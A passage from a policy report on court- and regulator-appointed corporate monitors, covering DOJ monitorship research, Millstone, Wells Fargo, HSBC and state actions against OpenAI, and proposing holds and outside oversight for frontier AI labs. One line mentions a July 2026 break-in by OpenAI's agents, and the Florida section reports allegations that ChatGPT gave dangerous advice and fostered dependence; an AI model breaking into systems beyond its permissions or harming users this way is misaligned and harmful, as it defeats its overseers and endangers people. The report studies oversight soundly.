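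The scope of the order is the hardest part to get right. Suppose a court appoints a monitor after criminals use a lab's model in a cyberattack, and the order covers only cybersecurity. A year later, the greater danger may be that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Alsup could add conditions as the risks changed, but his first wildfire conditions came 18 months after the 2017 fires, and a lab could release several models in that time. An order could let the monitor report any serious safety risk to the judge, and let the judge extend the mandate after a prompt hearing. The lab could object at the hearing, and the monitor would not have to stretch the original order, as Apple accused Bromwich of doing.

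## US Justice Department monitors: measured effects and shrinking use

Most corporate monitors, unlike those at Apple and PG&E, answer to the US Justice Department under a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. There have been enough of these for researchers to compare companies with and without monitors. Companies had fewer recorded violations while the monitor was on site, but there is little sign that the improvement lasted. The department has since almost stopped appointing monitors.

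### Companies with and without a monitor

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied 193 agreements that the department made with publicly traded companies between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor, most often over bribes to foreign officials. The study measured later misconduct using Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies for violations ranging from fraud to pollution.

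The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in violations at monitored companies with the change at similar companies that had no monitor. The comparison is needed because a company that has just settled a criminal case may behave better anyway. Suppose yearly violations fall from ten to six at a monitored company and from ten to eight at an unmonitored one. The method attributes the extra drop of two to the monitor. This works only if violations at both companies would have changed by the same amount without a monitor. The two groups had similar records before their agreements, which makes that assumption more plausible.

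Monitored companies had 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than the unmonitored ones while the monitor was on site. The average company had 46 violations in the 20 years from 2000 to 2019, which is about six in the 31 months an average monitorship lasted. At that rate, a monitor would prevent only one or two violations. The researchers' figure of 8 to 12 fewer violations applies the percentage reduction to the full 20-year total.

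| Monitored companies compared with the others | While the monitor was on site | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded violations | 18–25% fewer | 3–10% fewer, but could be chance |
| Managers' talk about ethics and compliance | 24–28% more | 25–31% more, but could be chance |
| Stock-market value of new patents | 17% lower, but could be chance | 56% lower |

After the monitor left, the difference in violations was too small to distinguish from zero. Gallo and colleagues conclude that companies' violations returned to their earlier levels.

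They also tried to measure whether the companies' norms had changed. They used transcripts of calls in which executives discuss results with investors, keeping only the question-and-answer part because it is less scripted. They used software to identify words that tend to appear in the same contexts as "ethics" and "compliance", then scored each company by how often those words came up. Scores rose while a monitor was present. The researchers say the improvement then disappeared, but their estimate for the later period is just as large, only less certain. The measure is also a weak guide to what happens on a factory floor, because the presence of a monitor gives investors an obvious reason to ask about compliance and executives an obvious reason to sound keen on it.

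Another test was meant to show that monitors reduced violations by improving these norms. The result was only marginally significant, and the published figure is positive, which would mean better norms led to more violations.

The researchers estimate that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, including the monitor's team, or about 2 per cent of a company's yearly net income. They also found that companies spent less on research while the monitor was on site and produced fewer and less valuable patents afterwards, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on violations. They suggest that these burdens may explain why managers lose interest in compliance once the monitor leaves. At a frontier lab, less innovation could mean fewer useful products, but it could also mean that the lab had stopped rushing out barely tested models.

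Monitors who served longer, or who had done the job before, were associated with norms that stayed better after the monitor left. These monitors had no significant effect on violations, but the study covered only 59 monitored companies and could easily have missed an effect. Three-quarters of the monitors had no previous experience in the role.

### Other explanations for the fall

Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. The monitored companies had paid larger penalties, and 78 per cent of them had to change their boards, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The fall in violations remained when Gallo and colleagues compared companies matched on features such as size, penalty and board independence, and again when they compared companies whose agreements contained similar wording. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured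 ones to account for the fall. Whether a company got a monitor also depended partly on which administration was in office, which has little to do with how a particular company behaves.

Another possibility is that regulators relax when they know a monitor is there, and so catch fewer violations. The researchers found no significant drop in inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency. But among companies that the agency inspected at all, they estimated about 23 per cent fewer inspections during the monitorship, which is about as large as the fall in violations. That estimate could be due to chance, but weaker scrutiny remains possible.

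The database records only misconduct that an agency found and penalised. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study in the Texas Law Review, points out that corporate crime is harder to observe than most violent crime, and that many of the laws defining it are broad and vague. Penalties can also come years after the conduct, so a fall in penalties during a monitorship may partly reflect the company's behaviour before the monitor arrived. A good monitor might raise the count by finding violations that others had missed.

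The count also gives a small employment violation the same weight as a major fraud. Employment and environmental cases made up 62 per cent of all violations, and foreign bribery only 2 per cent, although bribery was the main reason for appointing monitors. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether monitors stopped the bribery, though a monitor hired over bribery may make managers more careful about everything. The same method would work badly for frontier labs. If few laws cover how a lab tests its models, a reckless lab and a careful one could both have clean records.

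### Agreements compared with guilty pleas

Even if monitors help, the agreements that bring them in might be too lenient. Shirley's *Crime and Punishment* (2023) compares these agreements with guilty pleas and finds that companies with agreements later had less of the criminal and accounting misconduct that federal authorities punish, but more regulatory violations. The comparison therefore depends on what a researcher counts as reoffending.

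The comparison has a serious selection problem, because prosecutors and companies negotiate which kind of deal to make. By Gallo and colleagues' count, these agreements resolve about 13 per cent of federal corporate cases but more than half of those against listed companies. A large listed company has more staff, more regulators and more chances to be accused of wrongdoing. A company that pleads guilty may also lose government contracts or shrink, which gives it fewer opportunities to offend again. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but not for everything the prosecutors knew when they made the deal. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a monitor, since most agreements do not include one and some guilty pleas do.

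### Where culture counts in a US case

In the US, one employee's crime is usually enough to prove a company guilty, so prosecutors, unlike those in Australia, do not need evidence about its culture. Culture matters when they decide whether to charge the company and what to demand in a settlement, and when a judge sets the fine.

The federal Sentencing Guidelines reduce fines for companies with an effective compliance programme, and since 2004 they have required such a programme to promote a culture of ethical conduct and commitment to the law. A judge multiplies a base fine, which depends on the offence and the money involved, according to a culpability score. The score starts at five points, and an effective programme lowers it by three. With a base fine of $100 million and no other adjustments, this would cut the fine range from $100–200 million to $40–80 million.

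The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received this discount. Culture has more influence before a case reaches a judge, because a company with an effective programme is less likely to commit a crime, and prosecutors may decide not to charge it if it does.

Prosecutors judge compliance programmes with the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, a list of questions first published in 2017. They ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. They also ask how the company measures its culture, whether employees at all levels think managers are committed to compliance, and what the company did in response to the results. Later versions added questions about whether pay rewards compliance and whether the company spends as much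 on technology for managing risk as on technology for making money.

In 2024 the department added passages on AI to its guidance for prosecutors. Prosecutors now ask how a company manages the risks of using AI in its business, whether it checks that the technology works as intended, and how much human judgement remains. These questions are useful for assessing a bank that uses AI to approve loans, but much less useful for assessing a lab whose model might help a customer build a weapon.

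The department has since written guidance aimed more directly at AI companies. According to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026), it explains how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of firms that build or use advanced AI, which the department calls "super intelligence". The guidance does not create an offence, but it gives a frontier lab a reason to keep evidence that its programme works, in case prosecutors ever investigate the lab.

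A company's culture can also determine whether it gets a monitor, because Galeotti told prosecutors in a 2025 memo to consider the company's culture of compliance at the time of settlement. Companies have a strong incentive to look reformed at that point. They can easily show prosecutors a new compliance chief and a round of training, but it may take years to learn whether managers listen to bad news.

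### From one administration to the next

The department set its first general rules for monitors in 2008, in a memo by Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general. He wrote that a monitor's main job was to assess whether a company had adopted an effective ethics and compliance programme and put it into practice. He gave much less guidance on when a company needed a monitor.

In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, who led the Criminal Division, told prosecutors that many cases would not need a monitor and that prosecutors should weigh the cost to the company. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general under President Biden, took a more favourable view of monitors in 2021, and in 2022 she said one was appropriate when a company's culture needed significant reform. But Polite (2023), in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, said his own rules were much the same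 in substance as Benczkowski's.

Practice did not follow these announcements closely. Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One* notes that the division's Fraud Section imposed no monitors in foreign bribery cases in 2021. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that negotiates such deals for companies, tracks the share of agreements and decisions not to prosecute that included any monitoring, even self-reporting by the company. Its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) puts that share at 69 per cent in 2021 and 25 per cent in 2022, after Monaco had endorsed monitors. It rose to 52 per cent in 2024 and fell to 39 per cent in 2025. Cases take years to settle, and some years have few, so a single year's figure is weak evidence of the policy in force.

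The May 2025 policy was more restrictive. Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier?* summarises the test as whether the company could be expected to run an effective programme or prevent new misconduct without outside help. Prosecutors also had to review every existing monitorship. Gibson Dunn describes a separate policy for companies that report themselves but narrowly miss qualifying for no prosecution. It promises many of them a non-prosecution agreement without a monitor and a 75 per cent discount on the fine. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights Summer 2026* (2026) gives the discount under the current version as 50 to 75 per cent.

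The Criminal Division imposed no monitors in 2025, the latest full year for which there is a count, though it was still pursuing companies. The lawyer Sean Tonolli counts 15 corporate enforcement actions by the Fraud Section that year, more than in 2024, including its first indictments of companies in 15 years. In July 2026, however, Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported that the department was letting companies that had admitted wrongdoing go without any charge. Prosecutors will not impose a monitor on a company that has neither been charged nor signed an agreement.

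Some outside supervision continues under other names. Local federal prosecutors' offices do not have to follow the Criminal Division's policies. According to Gibson Dunn, the New Hampshire office required Old Dutch Mustard, a food company that had polluted water, to hire an "independent consultant" for five years. The consultant has full access to staff and records, and the company must follow the consultant's recommendations. These terms are much stricter than those for the consultant Boeing agreed to hire. Gibson Dunn's list for 2025 also includes two shipping companies with court-appointed monitors.

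More often, companies report on themselves. TIGO Guatemala, a telecoms company that settled a bribery case in 2025, must send prosecutors yearly reports, without the quarterly meetings that some earlier deals required. *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026) reports that the department's Corporate Enforcement Section will oversee companies' compliance with their criminal settlements. The section will focus on the right problems only if it hears about them, and prosecutors missed problems in Boeing's factories during three years of meetings with the company.

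### Monitors sent home and monitors kept

Prosecutors ended two monitorships at Glencore, a commodities company, in March 2025, before the new memo came out. They said only that they had assessed the facts and used their discretion. In September they ended the monitorship at NatWest Markets, part of a British banking group. NatWest Markets had pleaded guilty in 2021 to fraud in the market for US government debt, some of it committed while the group was under an earlier non-prosecution agreement. Prosecutors also ended their deferred prosecution agreement with Stericycle, a medical waste company, months early, saying it had met its obligations.

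These companies may have reformed, but the public cannot check because prosecutors did not publish the evidence. Ending a monitorship early also goes against the one hint Gallo and colleagues found about how to make reforms last, which was that longer monitorships did better. Their main finding, that the benefits end when the monitor leaves, could lead prosecutors to decide either that monitors are not worth the money or that they should stay longer.

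Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) notes that some monitors remained. One was at Balfour Beatty Communities, which manages housing for US military families. The company pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021 because its employees had falsified repair records so that it could collect performance bonuses tied to timely repairs.

TD Bank also kept its monitor. In 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion to US authorities. It had left 92 per cent of its transactions by value unmonitored for six years. Executives held the compliance budget flat as the bank grew, and employees joked about how convenient the bank was for criminals. The case had all the signs of a flawed culture that Hill and Shapira found at Wells Fargo.

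TD's monitor has a three-year term and much more power than a consultant. According to Gibson Dunn, such monitors write their own work plans, usually run their own tests and have wide access to staff, systems and records. The company must adopt every recommendation unless it persuades the department otherwise. At a frontier lab, a monitor with these powers could rerun a safety test, while a consultant like Boeing's might only watch the lab run it.

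### HSBC and the secret report

The public rarely learns what a monitor found. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its US business. It paid $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. John Gleeson, the federal judge in the case, insisted on supervising the agreement and had the monitor's first annual report filed with the court under seal.

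In 2015 prosecutors published a summary of the monitor's report on HSBC. The monitor thought the bank's progress was too slow, and managers in part of its US business had resisted criticism from the bank's own auditors. Outsiders rarely get this kind of evidence about culture, but the summary was only a few paragraphs, and the report was about 1,000 pages.

A customer who had complained about his HSBC mortgage then wrote to Gleeson asking to see the full report. Gleeson ordered its release in 2016, with sensitive parts removed. HSBC and the government appealed, arguing that employees would be less candid if their words might become public, that foreign regulators would stop sharing information, and that criminals could learn where the bank's controls were weak.

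The Second Circuit reversed the order in 2017 for a different reason. The public has a right to see documents that help a judge do the work of a court, but the appeal judges held that this work did not include supervising a deferred prosecution agreement unless there were signs of misconduct by prosecutors. The public therefore had no right to see the report, even though Gleeson had ordered the parties to file it. Non-prosecution agreements give the public even less access, because no judge is involved.

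Prosecutors dropped the charges against HSBC that December. Journalists from BuzzFeed News sued for the monitor's report under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2024, more than six years after the monitorship ended, another appeal court told the trial judge to reconsider whether releasing the report would cause harm.

Because monitors' findings are secret, Gallo and colleagues had to infer what monitors achieved from penalties and phone calls with investors. Tomy, one of the researchers, argues in Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* that the use of monitors needs more transparency and accountability.

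A monitor's report on a frontier lab might describe how to get past a model's safeguards or steal the model itself, so the arguments for keeping those details secret would be strong. The monitor could still publish how many safety tests the lab skipped, how often managers overruled testers and which recommendations the lab refused. A judge probably could not order publication under a deferred prosecution agreement, so prosecutors would have to require it in the agreement before the lab signed.

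## Millstone and Wells Fargo: restart and growth withheld until reform

Monitors under Justice Department agreements usually leave on a date fixed in advance. Two US regulators instead withheld something a company wanted until they were satisfied it had changed. In the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut shut. From 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stopped Wells Fargo from growing.

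### A plant that punished warnings

Millstone's three reactors shut down one after another between November 1995 and March 1996, though there had been no accident. NRC investigators had found that refuelling at one unit did not match the plant's safety documents, and the operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy, found safety equipment at the other two that might not work. In June 1996 the NRC put all three in a category of troubled plants that need its commissioners' approval to restart.

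According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996), employees had for years sent the regulator an average of 42 allegations annually, a sign that the company was not resolving them itself. The company's own review in January 1996 found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper by the NRC's top staff official, lists internal company reports from 1991 and 1995 that had found much the same. The NRC had cited the company for violations and taken enforcement action, with little effect.

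The order, issued in October 1996, set two conditions for restarting any of the reactors. The company had to write and begin carrying out a plan for handling safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. It also had to hire an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. No one who had worked on the activities being overseen could join the outside team. The team would have free access to the site and report to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter. Oversight had no end date and would continue until the company showed "by its performance" that it had corrected the problem.

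### Little Harbor's method

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, a small firm whose team included people who had run employee concerns programmes at other nuclear plants and a wrongful dismissal lawyer. The NRC interviewed each member by telephone and made both companies swear that they had no financial ties to each other. The contract barred Little Harbor from working at any plant owned by Millstone's parent company for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would not write favourable reports in the hope of more business.

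Little Harbor kept five or six people at Millstone almost full time. They gathered evidence in several ways:

- They interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 different workers in February 1998, asking both groups the same questions. Little Harbor chose the workers itself, from every department.
- They read the files of the employee concerns programme, an office where staff could take a problem without going through their managers. One team member read every file up to early December 1997 that suggested possible illegal retaliation.
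- They called people who had used the programme and took them through the whole experience, from the first conversation to the outcome.
- They investigated incidents themselves. They agreed with the company's finding that retaliation had played a part in the dismissal of two contract engineers, but found no evidence of it in a disciplinary case in the training department.

The team compared what it learned with 12 attributes of a good safety culture, then grouped these under four criteria that the company had set for restart. It rated each one red, one of three shades of yellow, or green, with an arrow for the trend. To pass, a criterion had to be at least middle yellow and not declining. The team used no formula to set the ratings. Little Harbor's president, John Beck, told the NRC commissioners in December 1997 that some ratings were subjective and that the team argued until it reached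 a consensus.

| Criterion for restart | December 1997 | February 1998 | April 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are willing to raise concerns | Middle yellow, steady | Middle yellow, improving | Acceptable |
| Managers resolve the issues | Middle yellow, improving | Middle yellow, improving | Acceptable |
| The concerns programme works | Low yellow, improving | Middle yellow, improving | Acceptable |
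| Managers recognise and deal with retaliation | Red | Red, improving | Acceptable |

The programme failed in December because many people who had used it said they would not use it again. Little Harbor then interviewed more than 30 of about 60 users with newer cases, and told the NRC in February that 83 per cent would use it again. The change could reflect better service, a different sample or both.

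That New Year's Eve, managers reassigned a popular maintenance supervisor, and his staff protested. Management reversed the decision within about a week. Little Harbor counted the reassignment against the company because it could have made people afraid to speak up, but gave the company credit for the staff's willingness to object and for the reversal.

### From red to restart

The rating for retaliation went from red to acceptable in less than seven weeks. Little Harbor had new evidence by then, including the second round of interviews, and it reported that retaliation complaints were becoming less serious. The company had also set up an executive board to review disciplinary action before it took effect. Even so, it was a fast recovery from a problem that had lasted about a decade, and it came just as the company was hoping to restart. According to Callan's paper, 40 of Little Harbor's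 111 recommendations still needed further evaluation and four had received no reply.

NRC staff checked Little Harbor's work by observing it, visiting the plant and reading 18 concern files themselves, and their findings agreed with Little Harbor's. They had also criticised its first quarterly report as too thin. But in the end they relied heavily on its judgement.

Employees took 199 concerns to the company in 1997, up from 96 the year before, while allegations to the NRC rose only from 71 to 74, the most for any US nuclear site that year. More complaints could mean that the plant was getting worse or that workers trusted the company more. The NRC's staff saw the increase as a sign of trust, because employees were going to the company much more often than to the regulator. The number of problem areas on the company's list fell from 33 to nine, but this overstated the improvement because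 the company had changed its rules for what went on the list.

In May 1998 the NRC accepted that the company had made enough progress on employee concerns, on condition that Little Harbor stayed. The NRC authorised Unit 3's restart on 15 June, and the reactor started up in July, more than two years after it shut. Unit 1 never reopened, but Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (2000), the record of a Connecticut state body's meeting, dates Unit 2's restart to May 1999.

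It is hard to say how much of the delay the culture order caused. A separate order required outside engineers to check that each reactor matched its approved design, and the company had thousands of repairs to finish. The long shutdown gave managers a strong reason to cooperate with Little Harbor, but the repairs and design checks might have taken most of that time anyway. Carroll and Hatakenaka's *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, a study of Millstone over several years, treats the regulator's intervention as one of several powerful forces behind the change.

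### Did the gains last?

Even the company's nuclear chief, Bruce Kenyon, told the NRC in May 1998 that he was very sensitive to how fragile the new environment was. The NRC kept Little Harbor in place after the restart to see whether the reforms would survive normal operation. NRC staff visited about every three weeks and carried out two evaluations, each lasting a week. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's* (Travers, 1999), the staff paper that recommended ending the order, found that the company had kept up its performance for seven months but that "some fragility" remained.

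At a hearing that January, the company told the NRC that it had resolved 47 of 54 problem areas and that requests for confidentiality had risen slightly. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked why more people wanted their names hidden if they trusted their managers. An executive replied that a reorganisation was under way and that people who had missed out on jobs wanted privacy. Jackson told the company to keep watching the number of requests.

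The commissioners lifted the order in early 1999. Commissioner Merrifield based his vote partly on the company's plan to keep paying for independent audits (NRC, 1999). NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) announced an inquiry into the 1996 firing of Millstone employees, after the agency's inspector general questioned how the NRC itself had handled complaints about the firings.

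Millstone's long-term record is good, but it is weak evidence that the order worked. The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) reports only three allegations in 2020, no more than the industry average. By then the plant had a new owner. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the owner's sister company, Virginia Power, sent in its own staff and introduced a new safety post and its own system for tracking performance. The order may have started the recovery, but it cannot fully explain the plant's record two decades later under different management.

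### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Wells Fargo's ethics programme failed to stop staff from opening accounts without customers' permission, though it went beyond a handbook and a hotline. Hill and Shapira note that the bank trained staff to spot conflicts of interest, and that senior managers could earn bonuses for promoting the bank's values and lose bonuses they had not properly earned. But the bank kept its sales targets for branch staff until autumn 2016, after the scandal broke.

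On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, as long as its total assets stayed within the cap. Within 60 days it had to submit plans to improve the board's oversight and the bank's control of compliance and operational risks. After the Fed approved the plans and the bank carried them out, independent reviewers had to check the work. The cap would stay until the Fed was satisfied with the results, and a second review would later check whether the improvements had lasted.

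Wells Fargo at first expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. The order scheduled the first outside review for September 2018, but the Fed rejected the bank's early plans, and the cap stayed in place for more than seven years, until 3 June 2025.

The full cost depends on how fast the bank would otherwise have grown. Bank of America's assets grew by about 47 per cent between the end of 2017 and March 2025. At that pace Wells Fargo would have added roughly $900 billion in assets. If it had added them steadily and earned 1 per cent a year on them, a typical return for a large bank, it would have made a little over $30 billion in extra profit. That estimate may be too high, because a bank with its reputation might have grown more slowly and because it could return spare capital to shareholders. But even a third of it would be more than three times the $3 billion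 that Wells Fargo paid in 2020 to settle the federal criminal and civil investigations into the accounts.

In December 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, and some of that misconduct had continued under the cap. The Fed concluded in 2025 that the bank had met the conditions for growth, but the public could not check that conclusion because bank supervisors keep their findings confidential. At Millstone, by contrast, Little Harbor presented its ratings at public meetings near the plant.

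### When delay is the penalty

A company can pay a fine and carry on, and it can wait out a monitor with a fixed term. Apple spent months of its monitor's two-year term arguing. At Millstone and Wells Fargo, each month of arguing further delayed the restart or growth the company wanted. The regulators did not have to calculate a penalty in advance, because the company's losses grew for as long as the problem lasted.

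Withholding restart or growth until a company reforms works only if the company can tell what it must do to have the restriction lifted. Both orders ended when the regulator was satisfied, so neither company could judge for itself whether it had passed. Wells Fargo's investors spent years guessing when the order would end. But if the test is precise, managers who know the questions can coach staff on the answers. Little Harbor's approach was a reasonable compromise. It published the criteria and the pass mark, but the company could not predict which workers it would interview or which incidents it would investigate.

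A regulator with this much discretion might also keep a restriction too long because lifting it would look weak, or lift it too early because an important company is losing money. The company may be reluctant to sue an agency it needs to please. Public votes and published reasons make both mistakes easier to spot, and the NRC provided more of these than the Fed did.

These restrictions also hurt customers. When a reactor is closed, its utility has to buy electricity elsewhere, and a capped bank has less room for new deposits and loans. In April 2020 the Fed relaxed the cap so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The exception was sensible, but it shows that a restriction is harder to maintain when many people depend on the company.

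### A hold on a frontier lab

Take the lab that promised six weeks of safety tests for each model and cut them to four days. A regulator could let it keep selling its existing models but forbid it to start a larger training run, or to release a more capable model or use one internally, until it met published conditions. They might be these:

- An outside team reruns named tests for dangerous capabilities and takes the full six weeks.
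- The team interviews a random sample of testers and engineers, and asks a new sample the same questions some months later.
- It reads every request for more testing time from the past year, and checks what managers decided and what happened to the person who asked.
- It reviews any plan to discipline, move or dismiss a member of the safety staff before the lab acts on it.

The old requests would be especially useful because the lab could not improve them after the hold began. The regulator would approve the team, and the contract would bar the team from working for the lab for at least a year afterwards.

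Under a complete ban on new models, a lab could look reformed without ever facing the pressure of a close launch, which is why people cut safety tests. Millstone had a similar problem while it was shut down, so the NRC kept Little Harbor at the plant after the restart. The Fed let Wells Fargo keep operating, so examiners could watch how it behaved in its normal business. A lab could likewise release smaller models under observation during the hold, and the outside team could stay for the first large release after it.

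Regulators would also have to choose what to limit. A cap on the computing power used in training is fairly easy to define, but a lab can get more from the same computing power as its methods improve. Wells Fargo similarly responded to its asset cap by building up businesses that earn fees without needing many more assets. A limit on what a model can do would be harder to evade this way but easier to dispute, because the lab and the regulator could disagree about a test result. Using both limits would leave fewer gaps.

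The Fed and the NRC already had the legal power to impose these holds. Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence, and banking law lets the Fed restrict a bank's activities to correct unsafe practices. Neither agency had to convict anyone first, and the NRC did not have to wait for an accident. No US agency licenses the training or release of frontier models, though members of Congress have proposed such powers. Without a new statute, a hold would have to come from a settlement with the lab or a court order, and both would normally require a breach of existing law. A statute would also need to give the outside team access to models and staff, protect employees who talk to it, and set a deadline for the regulator to respond when the lab says it is ready.

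Competition would make a hold more painful for a lab than for a power station. Customers could switch to a rival's newer model within days, and researchers might leave for a company where they could keep working on new models. Managers would therefore have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly, but also a reason to hide it beforehand. If a written warning could lead to a hold, managers might discourage testers from writing one, and testers who own shares in the lab might agree. The regulator could reduce this risk by imposing shorter holds on labs that report their own failures.

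Holding back only one lab may also leave the public no safer if its customers move to a competitor that tests even less. Millstone did not raise this problem, because every other US reactor needed an NRC licence too. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that every lab must pass the same tests before it trains or releases a model above a certain level. A lab that failed would then lose ground only to labs that had passed, or to foreign labs whose governments had not adopted similar rules. A long hold on a careful American lab would be hard to defend if a less careful foreign one was about to overtake it.

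## State attorneys general and OpenAI

No US agency licenses frontier models, but some state attorneys general already have legal power over OpenAI. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who typically enforces consumer protection law and supervises charities. OpenAI began as a charity, and in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to obtain safety promises from it. In 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation, sued the company and asked a court to stop it from developing new models without outside safeguards.

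### The price of a restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Under pressure from both states' attorneys general, it instead proposed a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) that the nonprofit would still control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in this case are "all of humanity". Neither state accused OpenAI of a crime, but both set conditions for not objecting to the new plan.

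The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, contains these terms:

- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A separate contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety.
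- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. It must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in its own power to appoint directors or a move out of California.
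- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Delaware's list is similar, and OpenAI must also give that state advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The remedies in California's agreement are weaker. It sets no fine for a breach, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The attorney general can use the 21 days to examine a change and go to court, but he cannot veto it. He can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review those changes, so he could not use this clause to have a dangerous model tested. He kept all his other legal rights, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

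### How close this comes to a monitorship

The table compares California's agreement with the monitorship at TD Bank, one of the strictest now in force.

| | TD Bank's monitor | California's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the company | An outsider | A committee of the nonprofit's own directors |
| What the authorities receive | The monitor's findings | Meetings with managers, and information that OpenAI supplies |
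| Who can require changes | The monitor, unless the bank persuades prosecutors otherwise | The committee, but not the attorney general |
| When it ends | After three years | When both sides agree |

For the state, this arrangement looks more like Boeing's first deal, in which prosecutors relied on the company's own reports and missed the problems in its factories. The committee's power to stop a release is greater than any power the prosecutors had over Boeing, but it belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit.

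The attorneys general of California and Delaware also gave up their best leverage early by letting the restructuring proceed based on promises, before anyone could see how the committee would behave. The NRC, by contrast, made Millstone reform before it could restart.

Some evidence suggests that the committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for data had caused delays at other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, reports this testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

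The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee oversee the company. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, although OpenAI had promised to have a second within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI also had not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision, or whether the committee knew of the warning signs before the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents.

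The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the critic Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays partly counter his criticism. But a committee of part-time directors with no staff would still depend heavily on what managers chose to show it.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The investigation became criminal later that month, after prosecutors read the chats between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the alleged gunman in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

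The theory is that OpenAI was an accomplice. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as being as responsible as the person who commits it. Uthmeier says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They asked for every change to those policies since March 2024, and for organisation charts and staff lists from three dates. The charts could help them work out who was responsible for what. But the published list of requested records does not include internal messages, safety test results or records of whether anyone at OpenAI saw Ikner's chats. Those would be better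 evidence of how the company behaved.

OpenAI denies responsibility and says it is cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* quotes a spokesperson saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged the company by early December 2026.

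### The civil complaint

On 1 June Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on ten counts. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists four for unfair or deceptive trade practices, two for negligence and two for product liability, and PPC Land (2026) adds fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave dangerous advice, fostered dependence and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent.

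The state wants damages, repayment of profits, a court order to end the practices and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. One misleading advertisement might cost $10,000 if the court counts it as one violation, or $10 billion if the court counts one violation for each of a million users.

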